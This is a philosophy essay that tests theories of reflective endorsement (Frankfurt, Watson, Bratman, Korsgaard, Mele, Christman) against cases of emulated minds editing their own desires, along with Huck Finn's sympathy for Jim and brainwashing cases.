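Millgram thinks Bratman has no argument for his central step, which is to infer that a policy speaks for a person from the claim that it holds her together. Covers hold a book together and police forces hold states together, but a state doesn't necessarily endorse what its police endorse. Millgram also imagines a man who spends lazy summer afternoons, year after year, working out how he would give away a fortune. His rule is to favour gifts that come with embarrassing titles, such as a Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. The fantasy doesn't express where he stands, even though it helps to connect his life over time, he has no wish to change it, and he would probably act on it if he got rich.

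A more damaging criticism concerns policies that are wrong in ways their owner couldn't have foreseen. Millgram describes a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s who has always trusted his old supervisor's advice, ignored outlandish rumours and kept politics out of his career. All three policies favour staying. If he drops them and flees, he isn't following any policy, so Bratman's theory can't explain why the decision is fully his own. Yet he is thinking for himself about as clearly as anyone could. Millgram concludes that people's lives are divided into segments, each with its own policies, and that no policy has to connect one segment to the next.

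In a note to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman calls this a "deep challenge". The paper argues that the norms of planning would survive a planner's own reflection because they track the conditions of self-governance. In a review of Bratman's next collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as this requires. They enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, and they have children and take jobs under capricious bosses, both of which make their lives much harder to plan.

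An endorsement check based on Bratman's policies would be conservative. Suppose the professor were an emulation considering an edit that would make him take rumours seriously. His policies would count against that edit just as they would count against one that made him gullible. The check would therefore protect him from corruption, but it would also block a change that could save his life.

Sayre-McCord and Smith raise another objection to Bratman. They ask whether Ana could have a policy of treating something as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If she could, they don't see why the policy should have any special claim to represent her point of view. If she couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to judging that the consideration is a reason. In that case the authority belongs to the judgment, as Watson said.

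They also object more generally that the desires a person ratifies needn't be her own. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, but that desire can be so central to her that she would be disingenuous to disown it. Sayre-McCord and Smith call a desire a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it stays stable through experience, new information and reflection. A desire can be strong without being robust. Someone might want to watch late-night films just as much as she wants to play the guitar, but lose interest in the films once she thought about it. A student who comes home from college every couple of months with a new set of ideals may hold each set fervently, but nobody would identify her with any of them.

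By this standard Ana's craving for recognition is certainly her own, since it has survived ten years of disapproval, and so is the disapproval. Her desire to retaliate may also be her own, if it is as persistent as it seems. In that case she can't describe edit A as removing something foreign. Passing the check would show that she was willing to lose the desire, not that the desire was foreign to her. None of this counts against either edit, because Sayre-McCord and Smith deny that robustness has any normative weight by itself. Addiction and childhood trauma can make a desire robust, and an editor could install a new desire that later reflection would never change.

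### What survives reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) defends a theory of endorsement inspired by Kant. She says a lower animal acts on its urges, but a human being can step back and ask whether an urge is a reason to act. For her, "reason" refers to "reflective success", so a desire gives a person a reason to act if they would endorse acting on it after stepping back. The obvious difficulty is explaining what ends the reflection.

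One answer that Korsgaard takes seriously comes from Hume. He thought that moral judgments express the approval and disapproval we feel when we consider someone's character from a general point of view instead of our own. We can't ask whether such feelings are true, but we can ask whether we have reason to be glad of them. Korsgaard finds in Hume's *Treatise* a test for any mental faculty. The faculty's verdicts have authority if we reach a favourable verdict when we apply the faculty to itself. The understanding fails this test, because the more we reason about whether our reasoning is likely to be right, the less confident we become. The moral sense passes, because it arises from sympathy, which we approve of when we consider it from a moral point of view.

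Korsgaard traces the idea to Francis Hutcheson, who was answering the objection that morality can't come from a moral sense, since we also judge moral senses and would deplore one that approved of malice. Hutcheson replied that we have to judge a moral sense from some point of view, such as the moral sense itself, benevolence or self-interest, and that we can't step outside all of these and still ask whether something is good. Hume accordingly checks morality against self-interest too, and argues that virtuous people tend to be happier. The self-interest check is useful because someone could edit a moral sense to approve of itself.

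Hume's approach runs into trouble in a case that closely resembles edit B. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will, valid but unknown to anyone else, that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. She would hate herself for suppressing it. But she has read Hume, so she believes she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts usually do harm, and suppressing this will would do good. Her disapproval now seems groundless to her, and Korsgaard says she would cure herself of it if she could. An emulated lawyer could do so quickly. Hume can warn the human lawyer that she will hate herself, but the emulated lawyer can delete the self-hatred too, so the warning gives her no reason to hesitate.

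Korsgaard responds that the lawyer has stopped reflecting too early. If she can ask whether her disapproval is a reason, she can also ask whether usefulness is one. A person has to test each motive she might act on, not just approve of her dispositions in general. Kant's test is to state the principle of the action, which he called its maxim, and ask whether one could will it as a law. A free will needs some law, or it would act for no reason, but nothing outside it can impose one.

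Korsgaard admits that this doesn't yet settle whom the law must cover. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment is a wanton, and someone whose law covers the interests of her own whole life is some sort of egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. Whom a person's law covers depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being a mother or a doctor. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard argues that without such a conception of herself a person could have no reasons and so couldn't act. Because a person's humanity is the source of her reasons, she must value her humanity to act at all. On this argument, Ana must go on valuing herself as a human being even if she stops being an administrator.

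When Ana steps back from her wish to retaliate, she finds that its maxim is to punish colleagues who criticize her budget. She couldn't will this as a law for everyone who runs a hospital, and the surgeon could hardly agree to it. The desire therefore gives her no reason to act, and she may delete it. Under this theory, we can also refuse to help the vengeful administrator become more vengeful, as Frankfurt's theory would have had us do. However wholehearted she is, not all rational beings could accept her maxim. This is an advantage of the theory if the argument about humanity works.

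Edit B is harder because Ana can describe it in more than one way. Her maxim might be to delete any standard she has failed to meet for so long that she is miserable. If she made that a law for herself, she would keep only the standards she already met, so she has a reason to refuse. But she might also say that she is deleting a feeling that hurts her and improves nothing, which seems harmless as a law. To choose between these descriptions, she has to know whether the disapproval is worth having, and she can't learn that by asking what she could will as a law.

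Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks Korsgaard why the reflective self must decide anything instead of just watching, and how it determines what its reasons are. Ana has to decide, since somebody is waiting to make the edit or cancel it, but finding her reasons is difficult. As a conscientious professional she would keep the disapproval, while as someone trying to live at peace with herself she would let it go. Valuing humanity rules out cruelty to the surgeon, but it doesn't obviously settle how much she should mind wanting credit. She must choose between identities she could give up, and an editor could make the choice for her by strengthening one of them.

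| Endorsing attitude | Source of its authority | What an editor would have to change to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment of value (Watson) | It belongs to the standpoint from which she judges everything else, and she can't disown that standpoint all at once | Her beliefs about what is good |
| Self-governing policy (Bratman) | It links her earlier and later plans and so helps to make her one person over time | The weights that the policy assigns, or her satisfaction with it, by adding a policy that conflicts with it |
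| Reflective verdict (Korsgaard) | The motive survives her asking whether it is a reason, given who she takes herself to be | The practical identity from which she reflects |

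## When levels of desire conflict and either can be edited

For ten years Ana has craved recognition and disapproved of the craving, because she couldn't get rid of either attitude. Now that she is an emulation, she can delete either one, and either deletion would end the conflict. People who trust the endorsement check expect second-order desires to guide this choice, but Suber thinks these desires have no special advantage over first-order ones.

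### The stronger desire decides

Suber separates two difficulties for an alcoholic who wants to stop wanting to drink. She may want to quit more than she wants to drink, but fail because quitting takes so much time and discipline. Or she may want to drink more than she wants to quit. Direct editing removes the first difficulty, since changing code takes no willpower. Suber suggests that one measure of a being's freedom is how easily it can make its first-order desires match its second-order desires. By that measure, a mind with editable code would be much freer than we are.

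Suber imagines a machine that already has a file of every code revision that would reduce its craving for alcohol, and only has to push a button to install it. If its desire to drink is stronger than its desire to quit, it still won't push the button. He calls this nearly a tautology. People often say that only those who "really" want to beat an addiction succeed, and he takes them to mean those whose desire to quit is stronger than their desire to continue.

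Suber calls a mind "reform-minded" if its second-order desires are stronger than the first-order desires they conflict with, and "reform-averse" if they are weaker. A reform-minded machine will use its tools to purge the desires it dislikes. A reform-averse machine may leave the tools alone, or it may use them to strengthen the first-order desire. If its weak second-order desire still causes guilt or hesitation, the machine may delete that desire. Suber thinks the kind of mind a machine has is a contingent fact, as it is for human beings.

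Suppose Ana's craving for recognition has strength 5, and her wish to be rid of it has strength 7. She is reform-minded and deletes the craving. If the strengths are reversed, she is reform-averse. If her shame about the craving then bothers her enough, she deletes her disapproval of it and keeps the craving.

Ana's first-order and second-order desires end up agreeing whether she removes her desire for recognition or her objection to it, so a psychologist who checked only for agreement afterwards could not tell which she had removed. If Ana still looked for her name in the annual report, the psychologist could infer that she still liked recognition, but not that she had ever objected to liking it, since many people never do. To discover that she had deleted an objection, the psychologist would need a record of what she wanted before the edit.

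Small differences in strength between desires also affect Ana more than they would affect a human. A human administrator with a wish of strength 6 and a craving of strength 5.9 would probably resist on some days and give in on others, possibly for decades, whereas Ana might make a permanent edit because of that 0.1 difference.

Timing matters for a similar reason. A human alcoholic has to want sobriety more than drink on nearly every evening of her life, whereas an emulated one only has to want it more for as long as it takes to edit her desires. This helps her if she gets the chance while hung over. But Ana might want to reform all year except on the night of the hospital's awards dinner, and delete her disapproval that night.

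The numbers don't reflect that Ana's disapproval is about her craving, while her craving is only about credit. She has no reason to delete the disapproval unless it loses her credit or makes her unhappy, so a reform-averse mind may leave its self-editing tools unused. Even a strong objection doesn't always call for deleting a desire. The philosopher Greenspan, discussing Frankfurt's addicts, recalls that as a smoker she objected to the ill effects of smoking. She would have been satisfied to drop the habit and keep the desire, if that had been just as easy.

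Watson could reply that Ana's judgment has authority because it represents her standpoint, however weakly it moves her. That may be right about which edit she ought to make, but Suber is predicting which edit she will make. His prediction also applies to the endorsement check, because Ana has to want to run the check and abide by the result. Suppose her craving has strength 7, her disapproval has strength 5, and the check, properly run, would forbid edit B. If strengths simply add, a further wish of strength 3 to keep to the check makes the total 8 against 7, and she leaves her disapproval alone. If that wish has strength 1, the total is only 6 and she skips the check. Adopting the check can therefore help someone who is already close to being reform-minded, but it can't do much for someone whose craving is far stronger than her disapproval.

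Because editing favours whichever desire is stronger, Suber gives up the hope that second-order desires could settle whether outsiders should restrain a self-editing machine.

### Agreement from either end

*It's Easy Being Free* objects that, on Frankfurt's theory, a person could become free by revising her volitions, and that the theory gives her no principled reason to change the desires she acts on instead. Suber makes a similar point, but about what she will do rather than what she should do. The two points reinforce each other, because if Ana's craving is stronger than her objection to it, she will probably remove the objection, and a theory that requires only agreement between levels provides no grounds for criticizing the result.

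The paper adds that when people's desires conflict, they readily change how they think of themselves to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having attitudes that don't fit together. A man who can't stop gambling may decide that he has always been a risk-taker and likes that about himself. This suggests that people already make something like edit B without any special tools, partly because changing the craving is much harder. Direct editing would at least make the two changes about equally easy.

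Frankfurt partly answers this by also requiring that a person have her will because of her second-order volitions. A gambler who talks himself into approving of his gambling fails this requirement, since he would gamble even if he disapproved. But an emulation could satisfy it with one more edit that made the craving depend on her continued approval. Ana could then crave recognition because she approved of craving it, even though she had reached this state by deleting her objection.

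### Where second-order desires come from

Whether the check restrains Ana depends partly on what produces her second-order desires. Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in brains to design safer AI, thinks these desires arise very differently in humans than in a mind that simply pursues goals.

A mind whose only goal is to cure cancer has a reason to want to keep that desire until it succeeds, because the desire will keep it working towards a cure. Byrnes argues that all the second-order desires of such a mind arise in this way, by reasoning from ends to means, and so support its first-order goals. It could not disapprove of its main goal as Ana disapproves of her craving, because it would have no other source of disapproval. An endorsement check would therefore give it no independent protection. If its goal were vile, it would endorse edits that made it pursue that goal more effectively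 and reject any that made it kinder.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that human second-order desires come mostly from an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". We feel pleasure when people we like or admire seem pleased with us, and displeasure when they seem displeased. We also feel a fainter version of this when we imagine their reactions, which he suspects many people do thousands of times a day.

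This drive shapes what we want to want because of how we think about ourselves. A person can notice a pain in her knee without thinking about herself. But if she thinks of herself as someone with an injured knee, she tends to picture how she looks from outside, and the picture feels good or bad depending on what her friends and idols would think of it. The same happens when she pictures herself having a desire. She regards the desire as truly her own if the picture feels good, and as an urge that gets in her way if it feels bad.

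Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. When she stays in with a novel, she will complain that she is addicted to a dumb book if her friends admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing. If they admire well-read people, she will blame her restlessness when she goes for a walk. He expects the same split between the desire she accepts and the one she blames to predict where she applies willpower and how she would change herself with drugs or therapy. An emulation of her might delete her love of reading if she had the first set of friends, or her love of walking if she had the second, and either edit would pass the check of reflective endorsement.

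Much of this is speculative. Byrnes attributes the drive to groups of neurons that nobody has identified, and he allows that some second-order desires have other sources. His everyday evidence, such as 13-year-olds copying 17-year-olds and ignoring 40-year-olds, is more persuasive. Even if he is wrong about the neurons, it is hard to deny that the people we admire strongly influence what we want to want.

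If he is roughly right, the human check is somewhat independent, because an alcoholic's objection to drinking doesn't come from her desire to drink. But it comes largely from another first-order drive, combined with the opinions of particular people, so a desire still influences her when she judges her desires. Watson could reply that the origin of a judgment doesn't make it false. Ana may have first thought that the work mattered more than the credit because a teacher she admired thought so, and the teacher may have been right. Still, if the teacher had loved prizes, Ana might have endorsed her craving for credit just as sincerely, so her sincerity is weak evidence that she has the right standard.

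Ana's case is especially awkward because Byrnes attributes both credit-seeking and norm-following to Approval Reward. Her craving for recognition may be a direct effect of this drive, and her disapproval of it may be another effect, if the people she admires look down on anyone who chases credit. Deleting the drive to remove the craving would probably weaken her disapproval too, along with many of her other second-order desires. Ana would need a narrower edit that reduced her appetite for credit but left her caring what people she respects would think of her.

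Byrnes adds that the people whose approval matters to us can change. Someone whose friends disapprove of her interests may stop mentioning those interests, lose touch with those friends and find others who think her interests are cool. Powerful people can choose their company, and since approval is pleasant, they tend to surround themselves with flunkies. Their underlings also become more like flunkies because they badly want to please someone important.

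Ana could therefore get around the check without editing anything. Suppose her disapproval has strength 7 and makes her refuse edit B. She takes a job among administrators who admire self-promotion, and after a year her disapproval has fallen to 4. Nobody has proposed an edit in that time, so she has had nothing to check. When someone offers edit B again, she accepts. Byrnes does see a mild stabilizing effect. What we want to be like also influences whom we admire, so people tend to seek out company that confirms their values, but this stabilizes bad values as well as good ones.

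Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward helps explain why people are relaxed about many, but not all, changes in their values, provided the people they admire would accept those changes. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. An emulated person would probably protect some of her desires firmly and let others change without much thought.

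### Two desires on the same level

Desires can also conflict when a person approves of both. Suppose Ana loves singing in a choir and loves gardening, and splits her 100 free hours a month between them. She could spend more time on either one if she deleted her love of the other.

Byrnes tentatively thinks that in a mind that pursues goals, one desire would not eliminate another in this way. His example is a mind with the utility function U = log X + log Y, where X and Y are the amounts it gets of two things it wants. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so in base 10, going from 1 to 10 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. For Ana, let X be the hours she spends singing and Y the hours she spends gardening. The table compares this function with two linear ones, in which every extra hour adds the same amount.

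| Hours singing / gardening | log X + log Y | X + Y | 1.1X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 3.40 | 100 | 105 |
| 90 / 10 | 2.95 | 100 | 109 |
| 99 / 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 109.9 |
| 100 / 0 | minus infinity | 100 | 110 |

With the logarithmic function, Ana does best by dividing her time equally. If she already sings for 90 hours, one more hour of singing adds about 0.005 to her utility, and the lost hour of gardening subtracts about 0.046. If she deleted her love of gardening, she would stop gardening altogether, and Y would fall to zero. By the utility function she has now, no outcome could be worse, so she keeps both desires. (This assumes that she judges the edit by her present utility function. The function she would have afterwards might count only the singing.)

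The linear functions don't protect her in this way. With U = X + Y, every division of her time is worth 100, so she loses nothing by deleting her love of gardening. Even a slight benefit, such as no longer having to plan around two hobbies, would be reason enough to do it. With U = 1.1X + Y, she would already spend all 100 hours singing. Her love of gardening would not affect what she did, and her only reason to keep it would be that the choir might close one day.

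If Ana's utility function is linear, valuing an hour of singing 10% more than an hour of gardening is therefore enough to make her stop gardening entirely. If it is logarithmic, with the same 10% extra weight on singing (1.1 log X + log Y), she would sing for about 52 hours and garden for about 48.

Real people don't weigh all their desires in a single utility function. Byrnes's earlier essay describes how the same plan can seem attractive when a person thinks about it one way and unattractive when she thinks about it another way. She can even undermine one desire by acting on another. Ana might delete her love of gardening during a splendid rehearsal, when she wasn't thinking about the garden. The logarithmic function protects both desires only if she weighs them together when she decides.

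Ana's conflict over recognition also differs from a conflict between singing and gardening. She can have some of each activity, but she disapproves of the craving for recognition itself. Diminishing returns still suggest a compromise. If a mild craving would hardly bother her and a little recognition would give her most of the pleasure, she might do better to weaken the craving than to delete either it or her disapproval.

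### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

Ana's disapproval of her craving seems wiser than the craving, so it is easy to side with the higher level in her case. But Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim was a better motive than his disapproval of it, and an endorsement check could have let him delete the sympathy.

*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) recounts an episode from chapter 16 of Twain's novel. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Jim, excited to be nearly free, plans to buy his wife and children out of slavery, or to have an abolitionist steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck's conscience torments him for helping Jim, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. He meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man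 is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgment "akrasia". Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because what he does against his judgment is right. In *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), they argue that he deserves praise even though he doesn't endorse his motive. On their theory, praise and blame depend on how deep the motives behind an action are and how well they fit with the rest of the person's deep beliefs and desires. Arpaly's later account, as Clarke reports it, adds that Huck keeps noticing evidence that Jim is a person just like him, though he never deliberates about it.

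Suppose Huck were an emulation and, with his full approval, deleted his sympathy while paddling towards the shore. He would become the character Rudy-Hiller imagines in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, who is exactly like Huck except that he overcomes his resistance and hands Jim over. Rudy-Hiller argues that this second Huck would be to blame, even though he acted against what he most deeply cared about. If so, an edit that passes the check doesn't excuse what the person does as a result.

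In Suber's terms, Huck is reform-minded in the canoe and reform-averse in front of the slave hunters. Jim stays free because Huck has to act on his resolution when his sympathy is strongest. Direct editing would have let him act on it earlier.

Huck then does something like edit B without any tools. He reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so there is no point in learning to do right, and he decides to do whatever comes handiest from then on. This doesn't make him a reliable friend to Jim. Late in the novel, Tom Sawyer turns Jim's escape from a locked cabin into a game. Huck helps Tom hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages Jim's teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, spiders and snakes.

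Clarke uses these chapters to argue that Huck's sympathy is no safer a guide than his principles. Even in chapter 16, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children and might lose them, but expresses no sympathy for the children. His upbringing has shaped his feelings as well as his beliefs. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions. A defender of hierarchical theories such as Frankfurt's can therefore make a reasonable first reply that Huck should reflect better, not abandon reflection. He already disapproves of selling members of a family separately and knows that abolitionists exist, so he has some reasons to draw on. But this reply implies that the check is only as good as the reflection behind it, and Huck thinks he has reflected enough by the time he gets into the canoe.

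A second reply is that Huck doesn't wholeheartedly endorse his principles. Holton argues in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that Huck already half-recognizes his sympathy as a moral motive. When Twain prepared to read the episode to audiences in 1895, he described it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton also draws on Twain's childhood in a slave state, where at ten he saw a man kill an enslaved man with a lump of iron ore. Twain believed the killer had a right to do it, yet it seemed somehow wrong, and he couldn't have explained why. If Huck is divided this way, he lacks the settled endorsement that Frankfurt requires, and the check leaves his sympathy in place.

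This is a plausible reading of Twain, and it would save Jim. (Holton doesn't know what to make of the chapters with Tom, which he thinks abandon any careful portrayal of Huck's psychology.) But on this reading, the check protects Huck's sympathy only because he has doubts, just as Ana's doubts protected her disapproval. A more confident boy, with the same sympathy and no suspicion that it was moral, would pass the check and delete the sympathy. Arpaly says that her argument doesn't depend on whether she has read Twain correctly. Holton replies that philosophers have failed to find realistic cases of people who act for a moral reason without any inkling that they are. That may be true, but the check would also fail with someone who had an inkling and dismissed it as weakness.

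The hierarchical theorist could instead deny that Huck's principles are his own. Rudy-Hiller borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in the grip of one. In Rudy-Hiller's version, a person accepts a norm if it moves her because it fits something she cares about. She is in its grip if it moves her only through habit, social pressure or the like. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood, for example, may suddenly realize that the rules mean nothing to her. If Huck is merely in the grip of slavery's rules, his approval of the edit shouldn't count.

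This reply is the most promising, but it concedes a lot. It gives authority to what Huck cares about, and he can be mistaken about that. When he consults his conscience in the canoe, he can't tell whether he accepts the rules or is only in their grip. Someone running the check would have to find out what he cares about some other way, perhaps by watching what he does when the slave hunters question him. That evidence would come only when Huck failed to do what he had endorsed.

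Clarke also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's reading of Huck. Bennett's remedy is more modest. He thinks people should give their sympathies significant weight and use them to check their principles, without always deferring to them. If a first-order desire keeps resisting a principle, the person has a reason to re-examine the principle before deleting the desire. Huck gets a chance to do this in chapter 31, when he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is. As *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) retells it, he can't stop thinking about Jim's kindness and companionship on the river, and he decides to protect him even though he expects to go to hell for it. If Huck had deleted his sympathy in the canoe, he would have handed Jim over that day and had no second thoughts.

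## When the endorsing attitude is itself edited

A person who deletes the attitude that would have made her object to a change won't have second thoughts about it. Anyone who wants to change her against her present judgment can exploit this by first proposing an edit that removes the attitude, then proposing the change itself.

### Two approvals, and a change she would have refused

Suppose one of Ana's colleagues wants her to crave recognition twice as much as she does (edit C), because people who want praise are easy to manage. If he proposes this today, she will refuse, since she thinks she already craves recognition too much. So he first proposes edit B, which deletes her disapproval of the craving, and accurately describes it as a way to end ten years of shame. She judges it by her wish to be at peace with herself and approves. A week later he proposes edit C. She now enjoys recognition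 and sees nothing wrong with enjoying it, so she approves this edit too, expecting it to make awards dinners more fun.

Ana followed the endorsement check both times. Her colleague described each edit correctly, and she consulted attitudes she really had. Yet if he had offered B and C together on the first day, she would have refused, because she still disapproved of her craving then.

Suppose an agent's endorsing attitudes lead her to accept edit B but reject edit C. B removes some of those attitudes, and the ones that remain lead her to accept C. The check requires only the approval of the attitudes she has at the time, so once she has made edit B, it allows C even though her original attitudes would reject it.

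Regular reviews don't help when an edit has changed the standard they use. Suppose Ana reviews her edits every January. She remembers that she used to disapprove of her craving, because edit B deleted the disapproval but left the memory. But she remembers it the way someone cured of a phobia remembers being afraid of dogs, and she has no wish to bring it back. She therefore approves the edits every year, and repeating the review adds nothing because she applies the same altered standard each time. A button that undid both edits would be useless too, since she would never want to press it. She could still discover in a January review that edit A had gone wrong, because her disapproval of retaliation is intact.

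Ana could block the sequence at the start by rejecting any edit that conflicts with any of her current attitudes. Edit B would then fail, because it conflicts with the disapproval it deletes. But this rule would protect bad attitudes too. Under it, Huckleberry Finn could never edit out his belief that helping Jim is a kind of theft.

### Locking the next level up

Perhaps Ana needs a higher-order check. Suppose she has a third-order desire to keep disapproving of her craving, because she has noticed that administrators without such scruples become insufferable. She makes a rule that nobody may edit her disapproval unless the edit is consistent with that desire. Edit B now fails.

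Her colleague responds by first proposing an edit that removes the third-order desire, then edit B, then edit C. If Ana has a fourth-order desire that counts against removing the third-order one, he starts with an edit that removes the fourth-order one. Each level she adds requires one more edit, which may take a few seconds in a mind that runs as software, and nothing protects the attitude at the top however many levels there are.

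Watson's regress has the same structure, but he asked what gives the highest-order attitude its authority. Here the question is what keeps that attitude from being changed, and an answer to Watson wouldn't settle it. For instance, Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction may stop Watson's regress, but an editor can produce that satisfaction by altering the agent.

Ana might make the highest-order attitude technically impossible to edit. This could be sensible engineering, but the protection would then come from the lock, which would hold whether or not she endorsed the attitude. She would still need some reason to think she had locked in the right one.

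A more promising idea is for Ana to check each of her attitudes against the others, with no top level. Watson's view suggests this, since he thinks a person judges each value by the others she holds. Ana's concern for her patients might give her a reason to keep her disapproval, if she believes that glory-seekers run bad hospitals. The colleague would then have to find an edit that she could accept by all her other values. That is harder than working down a hierarchy, though not impossible, and each edit she accepts leaves her with fewer grounds for refusing the next.

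### Two people with the same attitudes

Suppose that after edits B and C, Ana's desires, values and policies match those of Rosa, another administrator, who has always loved recognition and never seen anything wrong with it. A structural account of endorsement is based only on how a person's current attitudes fit together, so it has to treat the two women alike.

The philosopher Alfred Mele bases a well-known objection to structural accounts on a case involving two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully for years about what matters to her, and she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he has psychologists find out what makes Ann so productive, then has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same ranking of values and erase whatever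 competes with it. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, and if she reflects on her priorities, she approves of them exactly as Ann does. Mele thinks that Ann governs her own life and that Beth, at least at first, does not.

Cyr (2018) uses a similar case against Frankfurt in *Carving a Life From Legacy*. If brainwashers had recently convinced someone that a terrible crime was the best thing to do, many of us would deny that he committed it freely, even if he wanted his desire to commit it to be the one he acted on. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many philosophers conclude from cases like Beth's that responsibility is essentially historical, meaning it depends partly on how a person came to be the way she is.

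Watson and Korsgaard face the same difficulty as Frankfurt. Beth now judges philosophy the most worthwhile thing she could do, and when she steps back and asks whether that gives her a reason to work all weekend, she finds that it does. Bratman can say a little more, because on her first morning Beth's new policies don't continue any earlier plan of hers. In ten years, though, they will tie her life together as well as Ann's policies do hers.

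If the dean felt guilty and offered Beth her old values back, she would sincerely refuse. An endorsement check that took her refusal at face value would preserve the values the brainwashing gave her.

### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt accepts this result. He holds that a person whom a manipulator has given a whole new character, and not just some stray thoughts and feelings, is responsible for her later choices. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us and sometimes change people drastically, and he thinks it makes no difference whether the cause was a natural event or another person's scheme. He makes an exception for a manipulator who keeps intervening from moment to moment, because the victim would then be a puppet with no character of her own.

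His point about natural causes is a good one. Some philosophers think people lose their freedom when someone else designs their values for a purpose, as the dean did with Beth's. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that the usual difficulty for such views is a case where a natural force does the manipulator's work. If a freak brain injury had given Beth the same new values, she would seem no freer. The main rival view is that Beth is unfree because the change bypassed her own capacities, which an injury could also do.

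Frankfurt's reply is more convincing as an account of responsibility than it would be as advice about editing. If Ana's new ambition leads her to take credit for the surgeon's ideas, the surgeon can reasonably blame her, whatever her colleague talked her into. But it doesn't follow that her approval of the ambition is evidence that she was right to install it. On Frankfurt's view, there is no special reason to distrust an approval that an edit produced, so someone who adopted his view as an editing policy would have no defence against edits B and C.

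### Is a mind manipulated if it chose the edit?

Mele's alternative is to require that certain events be absent from a person's history. On his account, a person is under a kind of compulsion to have a value if four things are true:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to get rid of it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
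4. She has no other attitudes, now or earlier, that would support her identifying with it, except ones that somebody implanted in the same way.

Beth meets all four conditions. A woman who loves music because her parents played it at home usually doesn't meet the first, since she came to love it by listening. Mele can therefore agree with Frankfurt that nobody chooses their starting point, and still distinguish upbringing from brainwashing.

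John Christman also thinks history matters, and he considers how the person would have regarded the process that produced her desire. In his original version, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. The test also requires that nothing was suppressing her self-reflection at the time, and that she was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth fails because she would have fought the dean's plan if she had known about it.

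Neither account gives the help needed in Ana's case. The edits bypassed her reasoning, since nobody persuaded her that recognition was worth more than she had thought. But she arranged the edits herself, so she doesn't meet Mele's third condition. She also attended to both changes as they happened and resisted neither, which satisfies the main part of Christman's test.

Mele describes a man, Chuck, who essentially performed edit B on himself without software. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he wasn't wholeheartedly behind it and sometimes felt guilty or squeamish. He wanted to be a man who does as he pleases, so he hardened himself by being cruel more often, until the guilt was gone. Mele pairs him with Sally, a very kind woman who wakes with values like Chuck's because brainwashers implanted them overnight. Mele thinks Chuck is responsible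 for his cruelty, but that Sally isn't responsible for what her new values lead her to do.

That seems the right way to assign blame, and it treats Ana like Chuck, because by these standards a mind that knowingly chose its edits has not been manipulated. But Chuck's responsibility for his lack of mercy doesn't make his approval of it a reliable guide, and he would now pass any endorsement check he ran on himself. Historical conditions can expose edits that other people force on Ana, but are much less useful against edits she chooses.

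Edit C might still fail Christman's original test, because Ana's colleague planned it from the beginning and didn't tell her. If she had attended to the whole process, including his purpose, she would probably have resisted at edit B. But the test gives this result only if his plan counts as part of the process and the question is how the earlier Ana would have reacted. In later work, Christman considers instead whether the person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she acquired it. The edited Ana could read her colleague's entire plan and feel no alienation. If Ana had instead thought of the two edits herself, a week apart, there would have been no plan, and the edits would pass Christman's original test too.

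Mele's second condition is also awkward to apply to an emulation. If Beth were software with editing tools, she could remove her new values in an afternoon. But she would never want to, and Mele is concerned with what is psychologically possible for a person, not what is technically possible. On that reading, Beth still can't shed her values. Neither can Ann, so the condition does little to distinguish them, and the distinction depends mostly on whether the person arranged the change.

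### Approval before and approval after

Suber distinguishes prospective consent, which a mind gives before a change, from retroactive consent, which it gives afterwards, and counts only prospective consent. Applying this distinction to endorsement gives four possibilities.

| | The edited person approves | The edited person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **The unedited person approved** | Ana's edit A; Chuck's hardening of himself | Ana makes herself bolder and is embarrassed by the result |
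| **The unedited person would have refused** | Beth's brainwashing | Someone implants a craving that the victim hates |

The value of retroactive approval as evidence depends on whether the edit changed the attitude behind the approval. Suppose that when Ana's standards are untouched, she later approves of 90% of her good edits and 30% of her bad ones. Her approval is then useful evidence, because it is three times as likely after a good edit as after a bad one. If an edit also makes her approve of it, she will approve whether it was good or bad, so her approval is no evidence that it was good. Her disapproval would still be informative, because disliking the result of an edit that was supposed to make her like it would mean something had gone badly wrong.

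The endorsement check relies on prospective approval because an edit can't cause approval that was given before it was made. But an earlier edit can cause that approval, as when edit B led Ana to approve edit C in advance.

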